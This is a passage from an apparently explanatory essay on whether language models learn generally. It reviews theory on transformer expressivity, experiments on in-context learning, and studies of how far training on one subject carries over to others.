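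The guarantee doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. Most sequences have no program shorter than themselves, and for those the guarantee permits more mistakes than there are predictions, so it is empty. No one can build this learner, because no computer can calculate M exactly. It is useful as a standard because it shows that one learner can succeed on every sequence a program could generate, given enough data and the right bias.

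### The same preference in neural networks

Goldblum and colleagues looked for this bias in real networks. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. This probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence, and the largest version of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

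GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also had an untrained GPT-2, an earlier model, generate sequences of ten symbols using random weights. It too produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones, and training made the preference stronger. In another experiment, they fed tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, to networks designed for images, treating each column as a pixel. The networks still generalised well, even though the tables didn't resemble pictures.

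These results counter the argument that the no-free-lunch theorem prevents one network from learning many kinds of task. They are weaker as evidence that language models learn generally. A bias toward repetition is much less than an ability to find the short program behind an unfamiliar problem. Goldblum and colleagues themselves say that transformers, which almost all current language models use, can't carry out many simple algorithms because they do a limited amount of computing on each input.

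They also calculate how much repeated selection on a benchmark can inflate scores. If someone tested 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and picked the best, there is a probability above 99% that its score would overstate its accuracy on new examples of the same kind by less than 3.4 percentage points. But selection could still favour models that do well only on that kind of question.

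### What transformers can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens. A longer problem doesn't get more layers, so a model that must answer immediately can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that such models can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

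A person can track a ball under one of five cups through a list of a thousand swaps by following one swap at a time. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, a transformer that must answer immediately can't do this for lists of every length, however well developers train it.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate text before its answer, avoids this limit. The model can write down where the ball is after each swap, so each step requires only the last recorded position and the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that how much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write.

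| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

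Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any algorithm. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved in one step. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

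Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer design. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual kind of attention can also simulate any Turing machine, if there is no limit on how much they can write. In practice, the simulation can require a very large number of tokens. For a problem of n = 1,000 tokens, n² steps would take a million tokens, the most DeepSeek-V4 can take in at once.

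These proofs concern weights that someone could choose. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) studied an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it 2,027 rules, each stating what to write after a particular pair of symbols, and checked that it applied every rule correctly. A simple loop shows the model two symbols at a time and adds its reply to the end of a growing sequence. Together, the rules simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. Goldblum and colleagues say that transformers cannot do this because their input is finite. The two claims are compatible because Schuurmans and colleagues store the sequence outside the model, where it can grow without limit.

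Computational universality is almost no evidence of general learning, because a universal computer only has to run the programs it is given, while a learner has to find them. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that even a 4-gram model, which is essentially a table of runs of four symbols, is universal, and nobody would call that a general learner. Since narrow systems can be universal as well as general ones, the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1.

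### Why training may not find a procedure

A proof that a transformer can represent a procedure shows that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and makes many small adjustments, each of which should reduce the error a little. If no path of such adjustments leads to the right weights, training won't find them. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when every attempt at a question fails.

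Parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is a good example. Transformers exist that can do it, but *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) concludes that transformers can't learn it on long enough inputs. Changing any one digit changes the correct answer, but the paper proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has many strings for which changing any one digit makes no difference to its output. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers were also mostly insensitive to single-digit changes.

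The same proof covers a task called FIRST, in which the answer depends only on the first symbol. Chatbots can easily report the first word of a message, so "long enough" may mean much longer than anything people usually type. A model that writes intermediate steps can also do parity more easily by noting "odd" or "even" after each digit.

Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results don't show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. Their negative results do apply to learning, because training can't teach a model to do something that no setting of its weights allows. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is roughly right to conclude that, given these proofs, we can't dismiss general reasoning in language models as impossible, but that the proofs don't show that predicting text produces it.

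Theory that connects what transformers can represent to what they can learn is still young. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes much of the work on the first question as largely detached from the second, and makes an early attempt to calculate how many examples a network needs to learn certain programs. For now, the better evidence comes from experiments, including some that train small transformers on synthetic functions.

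### How much a prompt can convey

A language model that could learn any task would still have to find out which task the user wants. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, study this problem as a game between a user and a system. The user knows the task and writes a prompt. The system interprets the prompt, perhaps under safety rules, and a solver answers using only that interpretation. Mguni, Ma and Wang compare this to "cheap talk" in game theory, where one player has private information and sends free, non-binding messages to another whose aims may differ. The comparison is only an analogy, and their proofs don't assume that either side plays optimally.

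Their main theorem is about K equally likely tasks, different enough that no single interpretation would serve two of them well. If at most B units of information about the task reach the solver, the user's average loss is at least

α × δ × [1 − (B + log 2) ÷ log K]

or zero, if the bracket is negative. α is the probability that the user's task is one of the K, and δ is the least that confusing two of them costs. With 1,024 tasks, log K is 10 bits and log 2 is 1 bit. If only 4 bits get through, the bracket is 1 − 5 ÷ 10, so the loss is at least half of αδ, however capable the solver is and however much training it has had. Once 9 bits get through, the minimum falls to zero.

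Their example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Each number covers a range of severities that might call for different treatment, and a better model can't recover the difference from the number. A second theorem covers safety rules. If the right probability that a patient needs urgent care is 90% and a rule stops the model from giving a figure above 50%, its answer will be wrong even when it can calculate the right probability.

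Mguni and colleagues also derive bounds on sample efficiency. These help a tester judge how far to trust a score, but they don't show how many examples a model needs to learn a new skill. For M tasks with N test examples each, the true average loss is, with high probability, no more than the measured loss plus two terms. In the simplest version, one term shrinks roughly as 1/√N and the other as 1/√M, so four times as many tasks, with four times as many examples each, would about halve the uncertainty. Both terms grow if the user's way of prompting has moved far from a fixed starting point.

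The bounds assume that the tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that extreme losses are rare enough. The theorem about prompts applies only when the prompt carries too little information to identify the task, which seems unlikely for many everyday tasks. Ten yes-or-no answers can identify one task among 1,024, and a paragraph can convey far more information. Mguni and colleagues suggest using images and repeated exchanges to convey more. When the prompt fully identifies the task and the system's aims match the user's, both minimum losses fall to zero, and any remaining error comes from the solver.

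Language models are not universal problem solvers through prompting alone, but people face similar limits. A doctor who hears only "seven out of ten" over the phone can't tell what is wrong with the patient either. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to people, and nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions. If limits like these showed that language models can't be general learners, they would show that people can't be either. They rule out unlimited generality for any learner, but leave open whether a language model could learn as wide a range of skills as a person can, from as little experience.

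## Experiments on learning from examples in the input

A language model that reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" will usually continue with "dog". It may have learned from the two examples only that the task is to translate French into English, which it could already do. Researchers call this task recognition. If the words came from a newly invented language, the model would need task learning, because it could learn to translate them only from the examples.

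Brown and colleagues left open whether in-context learning means learning a new task from the examples or recognising one already learned in training. This matters for generality because a model that only recognises tasks can't go beyond what its training taught it, however quickly it seems to learn. The two are hard to tell apart in a large model, because outsiders rarely know what its training text contained. Some researchers have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on problems they generated themselves, so that they know everything the model has seen.

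### Small transformers and invented functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on numbers alone. Each training sequence used a new hidden rule that multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own weight and added the results. The model saw the examples one at a time and had to predict each output before seeing it.

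With two inputs instead of 20, a prompt might be:

(1, 1) → 1, (1, −1) → 2, (2, 1) → ?

Here the hidden rule multiplies the first number by 1.5 and the second by −0.5, so the answer is 2.5. One example isn't enough to determine two weights. With only the first example, the standard method of least squares would give the smallest weights that fit, 0.5 and 0.5, and so an answer of 1.5. Adding the second example determines both weights. Similarly, a rule with 20 weights takes 20 examples to determine.

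The trained model did almost as well as least squares, the best possible method for this problem. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memory can't explain this, because even the best of the 32 million sets of weights used in training would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new rule. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 sets of weights, the best of them would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the model did about as well as before.

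However, the model had not quite learned least squares. Tripling the size of the inputs doesn't affect least squares, but it raised the model's error after 40 examples to 0.58. Other changes did much less harm. For example, when all the example inputs came from one region and the question usually came from another, the error after 40 examples was only 0.004.

Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on harder functions, including decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. After 100 examples of a new tree, the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning such trees. The comparison favored the transformer, which had already trained on a vast number of trees of exactly this kind and so had far more of what Chollet calls prior knowledge.

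### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many rules a model must be trained on before it can handle new ones. Their rules had eight weights, and each prompt gave up to 16 examples with random noise in the outputs. They compared the model with two ideal predictors. One, which we call the memoriser, assumes the hidden rule is one of the training rules and averages those rules according to how well each fits the examples. The other, ridge regression, allows any weights but treats small ones as more likely.

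Suppose there is a single weight, the training rules were "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the new rule is "multiply by 2.2". Each example has an input of 1 and an output of 2.2. With the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, the memoriser estimates the weight at 2.66 after one example and 3.00 after ten. More examples make its estimate worse because they raise the probability it assigns to "multiply by 3", the nearer of the two training rules. Ridge regression's estimate improves, from 1.76 after one example to 2.15 after ten.

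Models trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like the memoriser. They did very well on those rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, the models behaved more like ridge regression, with a sharp change between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, more training data made a model more like the memoriser, while above it, more data on the same rules made the model better at new ones.

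It is surprising that the model learned to solve new problems, because its training objective slightly favoured memorising the old ones. A memoriser gets the best possible training score however many rules there are. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such behaviour as the best adaptation to the data under limits on computing. On that view, a small network should switch from storing rules to a general method once there are so many rules that the general method needs fewer resources.

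The variety of training functions matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how diverse these functions were. As diversity increased, their transformers switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for every function of that type. Similar switches occurred with some nonlinear functions.

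Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues found a similar transition with pictures in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They made each new task from a standard collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels of all the images in the same random way and shuffling the labels. A "7" might become a grey smear labelled "2". Knowing what digits look like then helps little, so the model has to work out the task from labelled examples in its input.

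With few training tasks, the model memorised them all and didn't improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which of its training tasks it faced, so it improved only on those. A large enough model trained on at least 8,192 tasks also improved on new scrambles. It could learn from other kinds of picture too. After 99 labelled pictures of clothing, it classified the next one correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A network that learned from the same 99 pictures by ordinary weight updates got 51%. But on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the model got only 19%.

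So the same kind of network, with the same training objective, can end up recognising tasks or learning them, depending largely on how varied its training tasks are. This is evidence against the idea that a system trained to predict what comes next can only retrieve what it has stored. The result may not be specific to transformers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that kernel regression, a much simpler method, also passes through distinct phases on problems like those of Raventós and colleagues.

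### Where the small models fail

The learning in these experiments is general only within a family of tasks. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer of the same size as Garg's on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves. Given a few points from a line or a wave, it predicted the matching kind of function. But when the points came from a weighted sum of the two, a wave running along a slope, its predictions were erratic unless one part was much larger than the other. It also failed on waves with frequencies that were very rare in training.

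A model trained only on linear rules with two non-zero weights out of 20 also did badly when all 20 were non-zero. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any built-in tendency to generalise. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on the outputs of small neural networks could also learn linear rules. This is consistent with that conclusion if linear rules count as part of the family of functions the model had trained on, which they arguably do, because a small network of that type can reproduce a linear rule exactly.

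These findings are hard to apply to language. Web text is far more varied than 32,768 linear rules, so a language model might be well past the threshold for learning general methods. But nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, or what the threshold would be for tasks as different as writing a will and fixing a program. A model's failure to add a line to a wave is also weak evidence about a model trained on thousands of textbooks on functions.

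Theory hasn't settled the matter either. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, analysed a setting in which in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, found that a few examples quickly remove doubt about the type of task, while the difficulty of the task itself remains. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, researchers are still studying how far a new task can differ from those in training.

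### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

Researchers can't control what a large model was trained on, but they can change the examples in the prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, including GPT-3, the largest, on 26 sets of questions, such as whether a text was hateful or whether two sentences meant the same. Each prompt normally had 16 examples. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Scores usually fell more, by 3 to 16 points, when they used unrelated text for the examples and, in one of the two ways they ran the models, when they replaced the labels with random English words.

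Many readers took this result to show that the models learned almost nothing from the examples beyond the format and the subject. The result is strong evidence that the models didn't need to learn more, since they could already do the tasks, but weaker evidence that they couldn't. Random labels follow no rule, so even an excellent learner could learn nothing from them and would do well to rely on what it already knew.

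Reversed labels are a better test, because they follow a rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive film review "negative" and every negative one "positive", and did the same with other two-way classifications. They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would get a low score. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, close to the 9.7% that a perfect reversal would give. The reversal had little effect on most small models. GPT-3 fell to about 50%, so it stopped following the usual labels but did not switch to the new ones, which fits what Min and colleagues had found.

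The labels in the examples have at least some effect on smaller models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that, on tasks they could do at all, models from the LLaMA and Falcon families usually did significantly worse when the labels were reversed.

Wei and colleagues also tried labels with no relevant meaning, "foo" and "bar", and large models lost little accuracy. On reversed labels, the original version of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while versions trained to follow instructions never fell below 50%. But those versions learned "foo" and "bar" better than the original did, so their failure to follow the reversal is poor evidence that they couldn't learn new labels. More likely, they relied more on the usual meaning of "positive".

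But a model needs to learn very little to pass either test. It can already tell a good review from a bad one, so it only has to learn from the prompt what to call them.

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the inputs instead of the labels. They replaced many of the words in each example using a fixed code, so that "school" might always become "apple". In a comparison condition, they replaced the same words with a different random word each time it appeared. Both versions look like nonsense and disrupt recognition about equally, but only the fixed code gives the model a consistent pattern to learn.

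On shopping reviews with 20 examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 64.7% right with the random replacements and 72.3% with the fixed code. With 50 examples, the scores were 72.5% and 82.6%. Across four models and four datasets, the fixed code helped in 13 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than 6 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher overall, but the fixed code didn't help it more than it helped the smaller model.

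The model may have noticed only that reviews containing "apple" tend to be positive, without working out the code. Even so, it would have learned this from the prompt, because training could not have taught it what "apple" meant there. The gain is hard to explain by recognition alone, though it is small, and these models date from 2024.

### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a newly documented language with almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book and a few other materials. *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper that uses the test, lists these other materials as a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. A model can't recognise a language it has never seen, so if it translates Kalamang better with the book than without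 it, it has learned something from its input. The original results suggested that models could do this, and many people took them to mean that a model could study a grammar much as a linguist does.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book into two parts, one with its translated sentences and word pairs and the other with its explanations of grammar. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored 100 test translations by how closely their characters and words matched a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

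| Material in the input | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The example sentences and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the book, but a model given only these translated into English as well as one given the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the model with the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. That gap shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers presented the sentences with a word-by-word analysis.

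The explanations alone roughly doubled the score, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model applied the grammar, because the explanations also contain Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test vocabulary in each kind of prompt predicted its score quite well, and that the explanations added nothing significant beyond this. They also updated the weights of a small translation model on the book's sentences, which took about an hour on one processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

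Gemini learned from its input, but mainly words and patterns from examples. A person would be more likely to use the explanations too. The book is a hard test of that ability because its author wrote it to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it. Adding a standardised list of grammatical features, such as word order, to the example sentences slightly improved Gemini's judgements of which Kalamang sentences were grammatical, so it could make some use of rules on a task that called for them. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also two years old, and a current model might learn more from the same chapters.

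### Instruction, concepts and experience

The Kalamang result suggests that a model may learn well from one kind of material and poorly from another. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* by separately examining how models learn from an instructor, from concepts and from experience.

In the instructor experiments, one model taught mathematics to another. Learners that could ask one follow-up question about each solution did better on all eight tests than learners that only read the solutions. However, the researchers trained the learners' weights on these lessons, so the result concerns further training rather than what a finished model can learn from its input.

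To test learning from concepts, researchers gave models written hints about the rules or structure of a task. The results conflict on which models benefit. In competitive games, hints made the smallest model worse and helped the larger ones. In logic and planning puzzles, hints helped models of every size a little, and the smaller ones generally gained more. On one set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 36% to 42% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 54% to 57% for one with 72 billion.

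Hu and colleagues used records of earlier games as a form of experience, and these also helped larger models more than small ones. They treated worked mathematics problems in the prompt as experience too. Accuracy rose with the first few examples, peaked and then declined, dropping sharply beyond about 900. Ordinary learners don't get worse with more correct examples, so the models probably struggled with the length of the input. In another comparison, three examples in the prompt helped as much as training the weights on 5,000. Three problems can hardly teach that much mathematics, so it is much more likely that they prompted the model to use what it already knew, which would be recognition.

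The models in that study are small or old by current standards. Stronger models can learn from experience in a more practical way if the software around them lets them save what they work out. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 126 tasks with many repeated steps, such as analysing several code repositories. An agent could save a successful series of steps as a small program and run it again later. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 109 tasks without this option and 114 with it. On tasks it solved both ways, it used 79% fewer tokens on average with the option. This made it much more efficient, but mostly at tasks it could already do, and the researchers had designed the tasks to reward reuse.

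*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn things from their input that they could not have known before. Experts wrote 500 long documents containing new knowledge, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country or the manual for a new programming language, and set 1,899 tasks based on them. Some documents altered real facts, so that a model relying on memory would answer incorrectly. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so recognizing material from training can explain very little of any success.

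With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. This is clear evidence that the models learned from the input, but also that some of the best models at the end of 2025 did so unreliably. Newer models may do considerably better. The scores probably understate what the models learned, because Dou and colleagues checked each answer against about 17 requirements on average, and an answer could fail even if the model had understood most of the document.

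Many of the failures occurred because models ignored information in the document. The limit that Mguni and colleagues proved on what a prompt can convey doesn't explain these failures, since it applies when the input contains too little information about the task. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its document, mostly to explicit statements. It also tested twelve methods meant to help models use such documents, and they worked little better than supplying the whole text.

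The models did worst when the document gave no rules and they had to work them out from experimental data or a simulated environment, solving only 11.8% of those tasks. Garg's tiny transformer was excellent at finding a rule from data, but it had been trained on 32 million rules of the same form. The models in Dou and colleagues' experiments had much less such training, if any, so their tasks are a better test of a general learner.

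## Experiments on how far training carries over

Unlike in-context learning, training changes a model's weights, and training on one kind of task can make a model better or worse at others. If a model had to learn each skill separately, training it on mathematics would improve little besides its mathematics. A general learner should improve somewhat at other subjects too, and it shouldn't need an enormous amount of data for each new skill.

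Some evidence suggests that skills build on one another even in pretraining. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models at intervals during pretraining on 91 small tasks. Some were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned the tasks in similar orders even though their training texts differed, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). They usually learned a chained task after its parts, but that alone is weak evidence, since a chained task is harder and would probably take longer to learn even if learned independently. The researchers could also predict much of a chained task's progress from tasks that the model represented similarly, which would be surprising if the skills were unrelated.

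### Practice under one rule, tests under another

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model with 11 billion parameters on a card game in which the player must use four cards to make 24, then tested it with a changed rule. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so a king, 9, 3 and 2 could make 10 + 9 + 3 + 2. In the test, a king counted as 13, so the same cards required something like (13 − 9) × 3 × 2. The prompt always stated the rule. They also trained the model to follow street directions using compass points, then tested it with "left" and "right".

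The experiments compared training by imitating given solutions with training by reinforcement learning. These scores are percentages under the changed rules. For navigation, they are the share of individual steps the model got right.

| Task | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
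| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Imitation made the model worse at every variant. Reinforcement learning made it better, though only slightly at cards. Many people concluded that models memorise skills when trained by imitation and learn general ones through reinforcement learning.

Later experiments suggest that the failure was largely due to the training examples. If the rule never changes in training, a model can ignore the sentence that states it without doing any worse. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the instructions during imitation training, and the model then handled instructions it hadn't seen. When the examples also included worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests, including harder tasks such as card problems with five cards.

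### From mathematics to other subjects

Moving to a new subject is a bigger change than altering a rule. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 open models trained to reason, and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other areas. They then trained copies of one pretrained model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, and another through reinforcement learning.

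| Test (score in percent) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies improved greatly at science and planning, but only the copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved at programming and kept its ability to follow instructions.

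Some of these gains may come from ability the models already had. A model that has only been pretrained often has the information to answer a question but doesn't give the answer in the form the grader expects. In Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a smaller Qwen model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give, on a broad multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it scored 45.7%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much about law or biology, so it must already have had the information to answer many of the questions.

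As with the card game, how far imitation carries over depends on the training conditions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with about 20,000 solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through them, the 14-billion-parameter model had gained little on other subjects and got worse at some. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on science.

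They also trained the same model on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its programming score rose to 43.8% and its science score to 53.0%. Countdown involves no science, so the model had probably learned habits that help with any hard problem, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. Smaller models gained little or nothing from the same kind of training and tended to copy only the length of the solutions.

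Hou and colleagues found that the amount of practice matters too. Their model had made eight attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning but had seen only one correct solution during imitation. When a model imitated about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, it did as well as the reinforcement-learning model on subjects outside mathematics, even though 98,000 of the solutions had wrong final answers. It did better when the solutions came from two different models. The larger collections contained more of the rare solution methods, and the trained models used those methods more on new subjects. Variety had helped Raventós's small transformers in much the same way.

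Training a model on one kind of task does not always improve it at others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models improved by 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task they were trained on and got worse by 3.19 points on others. The researchers then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. All the models in the study were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so training might carry over more in larger ones.

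Transfer also depends on what a model has already learned in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other areas improved models at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, but helped little with logic puzzles and tables. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games remained poor at them but improved by 21.8% at algebra. Since it gained so little skill at games, the training more likely brought out algebra it had learned in pretraining than taught it something new that it could apply to algebra.

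### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning ever does more than bring out existing abilities. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

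1 − (1 − p)^k

On a hypothetical test of two problems, the original model solves one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.02, so it averages 6% on a single attempt. Training raises the probability on the easier problem to 0.9 but lowers it to zero on the harder one, for an average of 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model averages over 99% and the trained one 50%. The trained model is much more useful even though it can solve fewer problems.

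Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models on one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's successful attempts at 25 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

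Even if that is all it does, the effect can be large. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. Many tasks that were practically impossible for the model become routine, even though it could already do each step.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the many-attempt score can fall even while a model gains abilities. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts, its estimated probability of success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise the many-attempt score, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can lower the score on other problems. Most of the later training in their experiment had this effect. It raised the single-attempt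 score from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, its 256-attempt score rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the best explanation of the conflict so far, because the researchers controlled everything their small models saw. They pretrained a model on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning made it more reliable on problems of that length but didn't increase the share it could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with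 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the model's ability, did increase that share for longer problems, including some with 15 to 20 operations that it had almost never solved. The ordinary mathematics and programming tests that Yue and colleagues used resemble the problems of 2 to 10 operations, since pretraining covers both well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model could apply its arithmetic to a new setting, such as teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over, even to problems with 20 operations, when simple problems in the new setting made up just 1% of pretraining. It failed when they made up 0.1% or less.

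Other experiments also find that what a model learns before reinforcement learning matters. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, by working backwards, or by using either method at random. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles raised the accuracy of the model that knew both methods to at least 95%, because it learned which method suited which puzzle. Models that knew only one method stalled at about 50% or 60%, and none of them learned the other. However, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features inside a network that became useful for reasoning only during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training created something new.

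Training improves a model's individual skills more easily than it teaches the model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed problems that needed both, and they scored near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Developers can therefore get more transfer by choosing better training tasks. A person who had learned two skills separately would often combine them without that kind of practice.

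### Conclusions that no training document states

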